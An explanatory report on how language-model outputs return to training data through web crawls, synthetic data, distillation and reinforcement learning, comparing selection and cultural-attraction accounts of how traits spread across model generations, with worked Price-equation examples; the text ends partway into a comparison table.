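# Do model outputs that re-enter training data evolve by selection or converge on attractors?

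## How model outputs get back into training data

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next, draws one, appends it and repeats. Developers train the model on a huge body of text, the corpus, by adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the tokens that actually came next in the corpus receive high probabilities. People wrote nearly all of the text used to train early models, but models now write a good deal of it. People publish chatbot output, crawlers collect it, and it enters the corpus for a later model. Developers also generate text specifically for training. So whatever a model tends to write, such as a particular word, a way of arranging an answer or a political opinion, can reach later models, and may become more or less common along the way.

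### What a model learns, and in which order

The model treats the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Training fits the model's next-token probabilities to the corpus. Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that an ideal learner ends up with the corpus's own next-token probabilities if it can represent them, and otherwise with the closest set it can represent. Real networks only approximate this, but they too learn from a passage through its small contribution to the corpus's frequencies, and they seldom store the passage itself.

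The most complete recent account of how developers do this comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases the data and code behind its Olmo models. Olmo 3 is small beside the commercial models of 2026, but their makers disclose far less. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes *pretraining* on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, most of them from web pages, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.

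At this point the model can continue text but doesn't consistently answer prompts. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers teach it to answer by applying the same next-token training to prompts paired with good answers. Olmo 3 then goes through preference tuning, where each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer and training widens the gap in probability between the two. The last stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a checker scores each one, and training pushes each answer's probability up or down according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get a push of +0.75 and the wrong ones a push of −0.25.

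*Distillation* can happen at any of these stages. The word means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.

When a model generates text, it gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the *sampling temperature* τ controls how these scores become probabilities. Token i gets a probability proportional to exp(z_i/τ). At τ = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. If the next word is "pizza" with probability 90% and "ribbon" with 10%, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 97.5% and 2.5%. Another setting, top-p, then keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a given total probability. With top-p at 0.95, "ribbon" cannot appear because "pizza" alone exceeds 95%. Ettinger and colleagues use those two values when they test Olmo 3, though they sample at a temperature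 of 1 during reinforcement learning. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that text from a low-temperature model has lost some of its rare forms before anyone trains on it.

### Four routes back

Model outputs get back into training data mainly through the open web. Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that most developers use, holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl as a source, along with pages that the company's own crawler gathered between March 2024 and July 2026.

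Developers generate other output specifically for training, so it never passes through the web. In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, sources labeled "synthetic" make up about 57 of the 100 billion tokens. Five billion of those come from Flan, a collection built by applying templates to existing test questions, so the model-written share is closer to half. Much of that share is human text that a model has reworked. For one dataset, the Olmo team had Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, rewrite mathematical web pages, which produced 5.6 billion tokens. For another, a small OpenAI model turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. Commercial models also train on model-written text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among its training data, and some of the synthetic data for Opus 5 came from Anthropic models that the company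 never released commercially.

Distillation is the most direct way for one developer's model to shape another's. To teach Olmo 3 to reason step by step, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples, most of them with answers from QwQ-32B (another Alibaba model) or DeepSeek R1. Developers can also distill a model without its maker's consent. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls the method widely used and legitimate, but accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models.

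Finally, a model is trained on its own answers. Reinforcement learning always does this, since it makes the answers a model has just written more or less probable. Conversations with users do the same more slowly. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions where users allow it, and on its employees' use of internal models.

These routes return model outputs to training at very different speeds. Olmo 3's Common Crawl text stops in December 2024, a year before the paper appeared, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers within the same run. A new model also learns from more than one earlier model. Olmo 3 trained on text by Qwen, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia models, plus any unlabelled model output in the crawl. A "generation", one round in which a model writes text and the next model trains on it, is therefore a useful simplification.

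### One passage through the loop

Suppose a tutor asks a chatbot to explain division by a fraction, and it answers that cutting three pizzas into quarters gives twelve slices. A ribbon or a measuring cup would have worked just as well. The pizza is a *variant*, one of several alternative forms that a text can pass on. It must get through five steps before it can affect a later model.

In the first step, *writing*, the model rarely copies text exactly. It composes a new passage, so it rewords explanations from its training data and may leave out an uncommon illustration entirely. What carries over is usually more general than the wording, such as using a pizza as an example, or just starting from an everyday object.

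The tutor controls *publication* and can post the draft unchanged, discard it, or replace the pizza with a cake. Other sites may then copy the page. Riis adds the systems that act on published text, such as search rankings and moderation, which change what other people see and reuse.

*Collection* does not change a passage's wording. A crawler fetches the page or misses it (Anthropic's skips pages behind a password or a paywall), and software strips out the layout code. But collection can produce many copies of the passage, because crawlers repeatedly return to the same site and store it each time.

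*Filtering* can do all three things to the passage: drop it, copy it or rewrite it.

### What filtering does to copies

Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots and cut them down as follows.

| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | – | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules | Spam, adult sites, text of extreme length, text full of symbols or repetition, languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
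| Exact deduplication | Identical documents | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Documents that differ only slightly, for example in a header | 9.8 billion |
| Substring removal | Repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more (14% of the remaining text) | 9.7 billion |

*Deduplication*, the last three rows, removes three quarters of the documents that pass the simple rules. Identical texts can be found by comparing a short fingerprint of each document. For near-identical ones, the team used MinHash, which splits documents into short overlapping runs of characters or words and estimates the share of runs that two documents have in common. If two pages have 100 distinct runs each and share 90 of them, they have 110 distinct runs in total, so the share is 90/110, or 82%. For its academic PDFs, the Olmo team targeted pairs with at least 75%. From each cluster of near-duplicates, the team kept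 the page with the latest crawl date, so a recent edited copy can replace an older original.

If fifty websites repost the tutor's page word for word, this kind of deduplication leaves one copy in the corpus. But if fifty tutors get differently worded pizza explanations from the same chatbot, all fifty probably stay. Deduplication therefore removes the advantage a text gains from being copied verbatim, but not the advantage an idea gains from being generated again in different words. Newer methods narrow this gap by comparing documents by meaning, but according to *CuraWeb* (2026), MinHash matching remains dominant.

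The Olmo team knew that removing duplicates discarded information, since earlier research had found that pages with more duplicates tend to be slightly better. It then reintroduced repetition using a *quality classifier*, a small program that scores every document by its resemblance to a set of good examples. The team sorted the web pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 bands by score, and chose how often to repeat each band, up to seven times. In the paper's example curve, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times.

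The classifier's definition of good text therefore matters a great deal, and it came partly from model output. The positive examples came from four collections: popular explanations from a Reddit forum; OpenHermes-2.5, which consists of synthetic instructions and answers; UltraChat, which consists of dialogues generated by a chatbot; and WildChat, which records real users' conversations with a chatbot. The negative examples were ordinary web pages. A classifier trained on these examples may well score chatbot-like prose above other prose of equal merit, though this is an inference. The nearest direct evidence is in *Gaperon* (2025), which compared four such classifiers and found that the choice of training examples can strongly affect how much test-like material gets into a corpus. It did not measure a preference for AI-written pages.

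Developers may also rewrite pages at this point. If the tutor's page is among the mathematical pages that Qwen3 rewrites, Qwen3 may keep the pizza in new wording or replace it with something else. Some filters act on opinions directly. When Ettinger and colleagues cleaned their fine-tuning data, they removed answers that mentioned other model developers and reasoning that excessively reflected "Chinese political values". The teacher models would otherwise have passed on both traits.

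The last step is *training*. The passage shifts the weights slightly, making the model more likely to use pizzas in similar contexts. The shift is larger if the passage appears seven times, and larger still if it comes late, since memorisation is strongest near the end of training. The text isn't used after that, and when the new model explains fractions, it writes a new explanation, as the old one did.

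### Model collapse, and a different question

Most research on this loop uses the term *model collapse*, which means the loss of rare forms and of diversity, or of quality, over generations of recursive training (training successive models on text that includes the output of earlier ones). Researchers use the term inconsistently; Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Three concern a model's error on real data, which must rise catastrophically, rise at all, or rise without limit. Four concern the distribution of the model's output: its variety shrinks to nothing, its rare forms disappear, whole clusters of forms vanish or merge, or it starts to include things that real data never contained. Under the eighth definition, collapse means that extra data stop helping as much as they should.

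The definition of collapse can reverse a study's conclusion. In one experiment that Schaeffer and colleagues discuss, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of retraining and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. A second team concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, since its error had stopped rising.

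Whichever definition is used, collapse describes what a series of models loses. It does not predict which of the surviving forms will take over, which matters more for opinions and dispositions. Suppose one model uses the pizza in 60% of its explanations of fractions and its successor does so in 80%. The first model may have run at a low temperature, tutors may have discarded explanations that used ribbons, a classifier may have favoured pages that mentioned pizzas, or a rewriting model may have added pizzas. The increase could also be due to chance, since every corpus is a finite sample. Counting pizzas before and after cannot distinguish these causes, but they imply different forecasts for the next model and, if the trait is harmful, different remedies. Selection and attraction, the two main theories of how culture changes, differ on which step makes a trait more common from one model to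 the next.

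## Two accounts of how cultural variants spread

Selection and attraction both began as theories about people. They try to explain, for example, why villagers tell much the same tales as their great-grandparents did, and why some details change. Both theories treat a culture as a population of variants, such as the endings of a story or the pronunciations of a word, whose shares rise and fall. Selectionists explain a rising share by how often people adopt a variant and pass it on, while attraction theorists look at how people change a variant as they learn or retell it.

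### Selection, with and without replicators

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the selectionist idea its starkest form in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), arguing that evolution needs *replicators*, things that make copies of themselves. A replicator's success depends on three properties: longevity (how long a copy lasts), fecundity (how many further copies come from it) and copying fidelity (how closely these match it). Genes are replicators, and Dawkins proposed that culture has its own, called *memes*. His original examples included tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots (Lewens 2024, *Cultural selection*). A tune that people hum slightly more often than its rivals will crowd them out, provided it doesn't change as people copy it.

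That proviso matters because copying errors can cancel the effect of selection. Suppose variant A gains 5% more copies per round than variant B. With faithful copying, the ratio of A to B grows by 5% a round, and from an even start A passes 99% within a hundred rounds. If one copy in five instead comes out as the other variant, A never gets much beyond 52%, because at that point errors undo all of selection's gains. Genes avoid this problem because they rarely mutate. Dawkins admitted that memes do not, at first sight, look like faithful replicators.

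Other selectionists dropped the requirement. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson adapted the mathematics of population genetics to learning. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, sort the forces in those models by whether they alter the variants. Under content bias, people compare variants and adopt the one they find most effective or appealing. Under conformist bias they adopt the most common variant, and under prestige bias they copy admired people. These biases change only how common each variant is, so Acerbi and Mesoudi count them as selection, although Boyd and Richerson preferred the term "biased transmission". The selectionists' models also included directed change from the start, through *guided variation*, in which people modify what they have learned, for instance by trial and error,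 and others copy the modified form without any preference.

Those models did not need exact copying either. *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd 2002) points out that 19 of the book's 38 models let variants differ by degrees and allow errors of any size. Gil-White's *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)* calls replication a "red herring".

Henrich and Boyd also show that selection can work even when individuals copy inaccurately. In one of their models, each learner observes ten people, misreads each one time in five, and adopts whichever variant seemed most common. If everyone already holds variant A, a learner will typically count eight As and two Bs and adopt A, with only about a 2% chance of adopting B. The population thus changes little between generations despite the copying errors. A variant with a large advantage can still spread, but a tiny advantage, of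 the kind that natural selection can build on over millions of years, would be lost.

In another of their models, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, say the best canoe-maker, and typically falls short by α. But the copies vary, with a spread β, and in a large enough group somebody beats the original through luck or a useful mistake and becomes the next person to copy. Average skill rises if the number of learners exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). When α is five times β, this takes 84 learners. If the spread doubles, it takes seven. No copy in this model is exact, and the random errors help average skill rise.

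### Transformation in a shared direction

In *Explaining Culture* (1996), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that traditions can last without faithful copying, because people tend to alter them in the same direction.

People often reproduce a cultural variant while hardly copying at all. In an example from Lewens, someone glances at a friend's cake and uses a general knowledge of baking to work out how to make one like it. The second cake may closely resemble the first, even though no one copied the steps. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. A real student writes the correct spelling in their notes, whereas a perfect copier would write down the mistake and pass it on to everyone who borrowed them. Claidière and colleagues therefore describe learning as partly *preservative* and partly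 *constructive*.

Constructive learning shifts ideas in a consistent direction when learners share the same tendencies. Human colour vision makes one region of red stand out, so a child learning the word "red" moves towards that region instead of settling on the first sample or averaging all of them. Colour vision doesn't single out a region for "crimson" or "indigo" in this way, and their meanings vary more between people and between languages.

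The point on which learners converge is called an *attractor*. By Sperber's 1996 definition, quoted in Buskell's *What are cultural attractors?* (2017), there is an attractor where the probabilities of transformation are "biased so as to favour transformations in the direction of some specific point". The word is a metaphor, since the point itself exerts no pull.

Attraction can look like faithful copying. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) imagines a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. If someone keeps feeding it its own copies, the page eventually turns black, and every copy after that is perfect. Someone who saw only those later copies would think the machine was working. Accurate transmission of a popular tale is therefore weak evidence that people are good copiers, because the tale may already have reached the form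 people would have changed it into. Testing how well they copy requires giving them a different tale.

### Little Red Riding Hood, told both ways

In Charles Perrault's 1697 version, the wolf eats Little Red Riding Hood and the story ends. In the version most people know today, she gets out alive. Sperber (2011), in *Cultural Attractors*, grants that the grim ending makes the story simpler to remember, but considers the happy ending too powerful an attractor.

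A selectionist can explain the same change. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Cultural Attractors*, compare the two explanations for how folk tales in general change. In the selectionist one, a teller who has heard several versions takes the most memorable as a model, while in the attractionist one, tellers construct their own versions and the way memory works pushes these towards a common form.

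Selection and attraction can produce similar results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all tellings of a story end happily. Under pure selection, tellers repeat the ending they heard, but each happy telling leads to three retellings and each sad one to two. Under pure attraction, all tellings are retold equally often, but one in five people who heard the sad ending add a rescue that makes it happy. In both cases, 60% of the retellings end happily.

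| Round of retelling | Happy endings under selection | Happy endings under attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 68% |
| 3 | 77% | 74% |
| 4 | 84% | 80% |

The two columns are hard to tell apart by counting endings alone, but comparing each telling with the one it came from reveals the difference. Under selection, sad tellings lead only to sad retellings, though to fewer of them. Under attraction, a fifth of their retellings are happy. If nobody has yet told the tale with a happy ending, selection cannot introduce one and the share stays at zero, whereas attraction raises it to 20% in one round and 59% in four. As Acerbi and Mesoudi explain for content bias and guided variation, the force of selection depends on how much variation the population already contains, while directed modification works regardless.

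### Selection as a special case

Claidière and colleagues aim to cover both columns with one framework, which sorts models of culture into nested classes. In the widest class, *evolutionary* models, the shares of variants at one time largely explain their shares at the next. *Selectional* models are evolutionary models in which variants reproduce, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. *Replicative* models are selectional models in which replication produces the resemblance. Memes belong in the replicative class, and much of the work that followed Boyd and Richerson belongs in the selectional class. Claidière and colleagues argue that culture as a whole fits only the evolutionary class.

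They illustrate this with a table of how many items of each kind one item adds to the next round. Their example is the Latin word "data", which English speakers pronounce "dar-ta" or "day-ta". In their made-up figures, each "dar-ta" leads to five more "dar-ta"s and four "day-ta"s, because "day-ta" fits English sounds better. Each "day-ta" leads to five more "day-ta"s and only 0.1 "dar-ta"s. Both pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, so without the conversions "day-ta" would stay at its initial share of 0.1%, but with them it settles at 86%. If conversions are negligible and one pronunciation produces more copies of itself than the other, say five against four, the same arithmetic reduces to ordinary selection.

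The format also handles chains in which no item directly produces another of the same kind. People who remember a folk tale tell it, and the tellings leave memories in others. If each person tells six listeners, and a listener needs five hearings to remember the tale well, then each memory leads to 6 × 1/5 = 1.2 new ones and the tale spreads. A selectionist could leave out the tellings and count only memories. Claidière and colleagues accept that this works for counting, but each memory blends several tellings and each telling is constructed anew, so counting only memories leaves out the steps at which the tale changes.

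### When both forces act at once

Most real cases presumably involve both selection and attraction. Henrich and Boyd argued that selection then decides the outcome, even when it is weak and attraction is strong.

Their example is what people believe about the Moon. A person at x = 0 thinks the Moon is a conscious being with moods and aims, and a person at x = 1 thinks it is a big rock. Values in between are odd mixtures, such as a Moon whose path obeys physics but whose colour shows its mood. In each round, learners pick somebody to learn from, and selection enters through a weight of 1 + sx, which makes people with a higher x slightly more likely to be picked. Attraction enters when learners infer that person's belief, because they shift it towards one of the two coherent views. A belief below a boundary m moves a fraction β of the way to 0, and a belief above m moves the same fraction of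 the way to 1.

In their simulation, 200 people start with beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with β = 0.5, s = 0.05 and m = 0.6. Attraction acts fast: a belief at 0.8 becomes 0.9, then 0.95, and after five rounds it is within 0.01 of the rock view. Soon nearly everyone is at one end or the other, and the only thing left to follow is the share p at the rock end. Using the Price equation, which separates the effect of selection from that of transformation, Henrich and Boyd show that this share changes by approximately

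Δp = p(w₁ − w̄) / w̄

Here w₁ is the average weight of people at the rock end (about 1.05) and w̄ is the average weight of the whole population. This is the standard equation for competing replicators. The rock view starts with about 40% of the population, gains 5% on its rival each round, and would pass 99% after roughly a hundred rounds if chance played no part. Stronger attraction makes the equation more accurate, because people settle at one end or the other sooner. In this model, strong attractors create the discrete, stable alternatives that selection requires, whereas Sperber had argued that they would swamp selection.

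Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that the result depends on a deterministic view of attraction. In the Moon model, nobody who learns from a person above the boundary ends up below it. In Sperber's account, attraction is probabilistic. Learners usually move towards an attractor, but some move away from it or end up near another.

A small change to the Moon model shows that the outcome depends on both the rock view's advantage and the rate at which learners switch views. If, once the two camps have formed, 2% of the people who learn from a rock believer come away thinking that the Moon is conscious, and nobody switches the other way, the rock view no longer takes over. Its share settles at 58%. If the switching rate exceeds about 4.8%, it outweighs the 5% advantage and the rock view dies out, even though selection still favours it.

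Claidière and Sperber's other complaint, as Acerbi and Mesoudi explain it, is that Henrich and Boyd placed the favoured belief exactly on an attractor. Claidière and Sperber modelled how many cigarettes people smoke a day, from 0 to 30. Newcomers prefer to learn from light smokers, but their own habit then tends towards either 0 or 25. Even if attraction is deterministic, the population doesn't stay at the number that selection favours, but ends up at 0 or 25, depending on which side of the boundary between them that number falls.

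Henrich and Boyd's mathematics is sound, and it refutes the claim that strong attraction makes selection irrelevant. But their conclusion holds only if crossings between attractors are rare compared with the selective advantage, and how rare they are has to be measured. Acerbi and Mesoudi find Claidière and Sperber's position intuitively more convincing, and they also doubt that models alone can settle the matter. Even on Henrich and Boyd's assumptions, attraction determines which beliefs remain for selection to act on.

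### What counts as an attractor

The two camps could argue past each other partly because "attractor" had several meanings. Buskell finds four in the literature: a pattern in how individuals transform variants, a point around which variants cluster, a variant whose share is growing, and an equilibrium at which the shares settle. A variant can be an attractor in some of these senses but not others. In the selection column for Little Red Riding Hood, the happy ending's share grows and it would eventually take over, so it is an attractor in the last two senses, even though no teller changes an ending.

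Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase, so they can call selection a special case of attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi call this the extended notion and object that it covers every directional change in culture, including changes that selectionists had modelled for decades. They propose a narrow notion that applies only to the transformation of variants during transmission. Lewens also rejects the extended notion as too broad. This report uses "attraction" in the narrow sense from here on, because attraction and selection can then be rival explanations of the same rise in a variant's frequency.

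The balance between selection and attraction varies by subject. Parents usually choose a baby's name from existing names and seldom alter it, so names spread mainly by selection. Cinderella is rarely retold word for word, so the story can change with each telling. Some skills, such as tying a Windsor knot, fail if even one step is wrong. The medium also matters. Sharing a post online reproduces it exactly, but when Facebook users had to copy and paste a text by hand, Adamic and colleagues (2014) found a mutation rate of 11%. Some of the changes were directional, as when conservatives turned a line about people who can't afford health insurance into a complaint about government involvement.

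The balance also depends on what one counts as the variant. Two tellers of Cinderella may keep the plot but reword every sentence, so transmission is faithful for the plot and constructive for the wording. Acerbi and Mesoudi think that selection and attraction often act on the same tradition at different levels. Undead beings in general may be popular because of attraction, since they break just enough of our expectations to be memorable, but Dracula's fame among the undead has to be explained by selection.

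Acerbi and Mesoudi knew of only one experiment that explicitly compared the two forces. Eriksson and Coultas (2014) had some participants retell stories along a chain, which allows transformation, and had others choose which stories to read and pass on unaltered, which allows only selection. Both processes favoured disgusting material. Mildly disgusting material had vanished by the end of the selection-only chains, but some of it survived in the retelling chains. Acerbi and Mesoudi take this to suggest that selection had the larger effect. However, both forces acted in the same direction, so the experiment could not show which would prevail if they were opposed.

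More fundamentally, Morin doubts that copying and modifying can be separated. Medieval scribes introduced many of their errors while trying to correct the text they were copying. A right guess restored the original wording and a wrong one created a new variant, so the same mental process both preserved and changed the text. Morin therefore refuses to equate attraction with guided variation, in which people first copy faithfully and only then modify what they copied.

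### Explanations that need both

Lewens argues, by analogy with evolutionary developmental biology, that the theories answer different parts of one question. Biologists in that field study how an organism's development makes some traits easy for mutations to produce and others nearly impossible. Natural selection then acts on the resulting variation. In culture, attraction would likewise explain which variants people readily come up with, and selection would explain which of these spread.

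Selection and attraction can also work together more closely than this division of labour implies. Lewens imagines two designs of ship's compass, A and B, where B works better and is also easier to understand. People who see a B can work out how to build one without imitating anybody's movements, so B becomes common through attraction. If a still better compass, C, is much easier to invent for someone who knows how to build a B, then the more B-builders there are, the sooner one of them will invent C. Attraction makes B common here, just as selection makes a successful intermediate form common in selectionist explanations of how eyes gradually improved. In both cases, the next improvement then has more places to arise.

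This only works if the easy design is a step towards the better one. An attractor could just as well be a design that leads to nothing better, and Lewens notes that a superior design may be harder to understand than an inferior one.

### Does an attractor explain anything?

Critics have accused attraction theorists of circular reasoning. They say, for example, that the theorists explain why people everywhere tell Little Red Riding Hood with a happy ending by calling that ending an attractor, but identify it as an attractor because people everywhere tell it that way. *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, 2018) quotes one critic's complaint that calling a custom an attractor "simply repeats the fact" that people transmit it often and stably.

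Attraction theorists agree that calling something an attractor explains nothing. They treat an attractor as a statistical summary, like life expectancy, rather than a cause. The explanation must come from *factors of attraction*, the causes that bias how people transform what they learn. This fits the standard in *Selection and attraction in cultural evolution* (Sperber 1997), where a mechanistic explanation breaks a complex causal relationship into more elementary ones. *Cultural Attractor Theory and Explanation* (Buskell 2017) similarly recasts the theory as a theory of forces. Selectionists have faced the same charge, since "the fittest survive" is empty if fitness just means survival. Biologists avoid this circularity by identifying what makes an animal fit, such as running speed, and measuring it separately from the animal's number of offspring.

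Attraction theorists can do the same if they measure the factor without looking at the tradition it should explain. This seems feasible for colour words. Some languages have a separate word for blue, while others use one word for both blue and green. Claidière and Sperber cite evidence that ultraviolet light and nearby large bodies of water may influence which system becomes stable, and both factors can be measured without studying the local language. In a laboratory study by Xu and colleagues (2013), which Acerbi and Mesoudi describe, participants learned arbitrary pairings of invented words and colours, and each then taught the next in a chain of 13. The invented vocabularies gradually came to resemble those of real languages.

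A study of portraits illustrates this reply and its limits. During the Renaissance, a growing proportion of painted sitters looked straight at the viewer. In 2013, Morin had proposed that this happened because people find a direct gaze more attractive and more arresting. Psychologists can test that without looking at any Renaissance painting, and even very young babies prefer pictures of faces that look at them. So the explanation isn't circular, and it could have turned out false. Lewens observes that this isn't true of the wider theory, because almost any history of portraiture would have been consistent with attraction towards something, so only claims about particular factors can be tested.

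Yet the babies' preference doesn't explain how direct gazes became common. Younger painters used them more than their elders had, but individual painters did not shift towards them over their careers. This would be attraction if the younger painters altered the style they learned, and selection if they copied the older portraits that already had a direct gaze. Morin concedes that the study can't distinguish the two. Doing so would require records of which portraits each apprentice learned from, to compare with the ones they later painted.

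## What each account predicts for retrained models

Morin lacked records of ancestry for Renaissance portraits. A developer who retrains a language model can keep such records by saving every passage the first model writes, which passages the filter keeps, and what the next model writes. But the developer first has to decide what counts as a variant and what counts as a copy of one.

### Documents, phrases and dispositions

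Copies of a whole document are the easiest to identify, since two files either match or differ, but a whole document is a poor replicator because deduplication removes exact reposts and keeps reworded ones. If fifty sites repost a page word for word, deduplication keeps one, so each repost leaves a fiftieth of a descendant on average. A thoroughly reworded version probably leaves a whole one. Dawkins counted copying fidelity among a replicator's strengths, but deduplication makes it a handicap.

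The Olmo team's limit on repeated stretches of text is 500 bytes, or about eighty English words, so a shorter stock sentence can avoid the penalty and remain in thousands of otherwise different documents.

The third candidate is a disposition in the weights, such as a tendency to explain fractions with pizzas or to favour one side of a political question. A disposition is copied if the next model, given the same prompts, shows it about as often as its predecessor did. This can happen without the model copying any document. If 10% of the training passages on fractions mention a pizza, a learner that matches the corpus's frequencies will mention one in 10% of its own explanations, even if it words every explanation afresh. Counting mentions of pizza would reveal this inheritance even though comparing documents would show no copying. Selection can act on such dispositions because any change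 that a filter makes to their frequency carries over to the next model.

One could also treat the whole model as the variant. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, does this for systems that design their own successors. Each program determines which successors it is likely to propose, and people determine its fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants get. Average fitness can fall towards zero under these rules, but Harris proves that it converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of programs just like itself. The second condition is a weak form of Dawkins's copying fidelity. Text that re-enters training data carries much less than a whole model, however, so passages and the forms in them are more useful units here.

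### The Price equation

Henrich and Boyd analysed their Moon model with an equation that George Price published in 1970. It splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The population here is the set of passages a model has written, and z is 1 if a passage contains a certain word and 0 if it doesn't. The average z̄ is the share of passages with the word, and Δz̄ is the change in that share by the next round. A passage's fitness w is the number of passages in the next round that descend from it, and w̄ is the average fitness.

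The first term, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if passages with the word leave more descendants than passages without it, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the word makes no difference. The second term measures transformation. Δz is the average z of a passage's descendants minus the passage's own z, and E is the average over all passages. The weight w makes passages with many descendants count for more.

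The derivation in Frank (2012), *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, takes two lines. Let qᵢ be the share of passages of type i, and let qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄ be the share of new passages that descend from type i, whatever the new passages themselves contain. If zᵢ′ is the average trait of those descendants, then

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The first sum on the right equals the covariance term and the second equals the transformation term.

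Copying errors make the second term positive or negative only if they lean consistently in one direction. Nettle, in *What is cultural evolution like?*, gives the example of noses: if children's noses are as often longer than their parents' as shorter, the errors cancel and the term stays at zero. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that the term is usually negligible for genes, because the machinery that replicates DNA works the same way whatever the DNA encodes, but rarely negligible for people, who have preferences about what they pass on. An ideal language model would be like DNA replication, since training rewards it for matching frequencies regardless of content. Real models differ because of low sampling temperatures, limited capacity, habits from earlier training and instructions to rewrite. Any consistent bias these produce is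 part of the second term.

Applying the equation to culture requires a way to count descendants. El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, built a general framework for this because researchers had not agreed on a definition of cultural fitness or selection. Nettle explains that the framework allows any number of cultural parents with unequal influence. A person's fitness is then the average strength of their influence on the next generation.

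A passage by a retrained model has millions of parents, nearly all with a tiny influence. Nettle repeats the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's warning that something with too many parents effectively has none. A developer can still measure the totals in Frank's derivation if we assume that a passage's influence is proportional to how often it appears in the training set. This takes only three numbers: a word's share of the first model's output, of the training set after filtering, and of the next model's output. The change from the first to the second is the selection term, and the change from the second to the third is the transformation term. This works as long as the filter drops or repeats passages without rewriting them, and nobody adds text from elsewhere.

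### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation is an identity that holds for any two linked populations, so by itself it predicts nothing about the next round. Critics whom Frank quotes compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank accepts the word "tautology" but finds the equation useful for separating selection from everything else. A forecast needs further assumptions, such as that the next filter will select for the same traits as this one.

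"Everything else" includes the effect of fresh human data, which have no ancestors in the previous model's output. If people start using a word more, its rise will look like transformation unless the developer counts the human text separately. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, warns that the second term also picks up changes in the environment when selection is strong or depends on how common a variant is. Mesoudi therefore modelled selection and transformation directly.

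The split also depends on the level of analysis. Frank shows that the change within each unit can itself be split into selection and transformation among its parts. Suppose a developer has a model write four drafts of every passage and keeps one, choosing a draft that has the word whenever there is one. If each draft of a passage that lacked the word has a 5% chance of adding it, the word enters 18.5% of those passages. At the level of passages, this change is all transformation, because every passage leaves exactly one descendant. At the level of drafts, selection accounts for 13.5 of the 18.5 percentage points.

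### One word, two histories

Suppose a word appears in 10% of the passages a model writes, and consider two ways in which it might become more common.

(a) A filter keeps passages with the word 1.5 times as often as passages without it, and the next model reproduces the filtered frequencies. If w is 1.5 for passages with the word and 1 for the rest, then w̄ = 1.05. The average of w × z is 0.15 and the word's starting frequency is 0.1, so the covariance is 0.15 − 1.05 × 0.1 = 0.045. Dividing by 1.05 gives a rise of 4.3 percentage points in the word's frequency. The transformation term is zero because the model reproduces the filtered frequencies unchanged.

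(b) With no filter, every passage leaves one descendant, so the selection term is zero. A rewriting model adds the word to 5% of the passages that lack it and drops it from 2% of those that have it. The average change is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.043, again 4.3 percentage points.

| Generation | (a) Filtering | (b) Rewriting | (b) starting from 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
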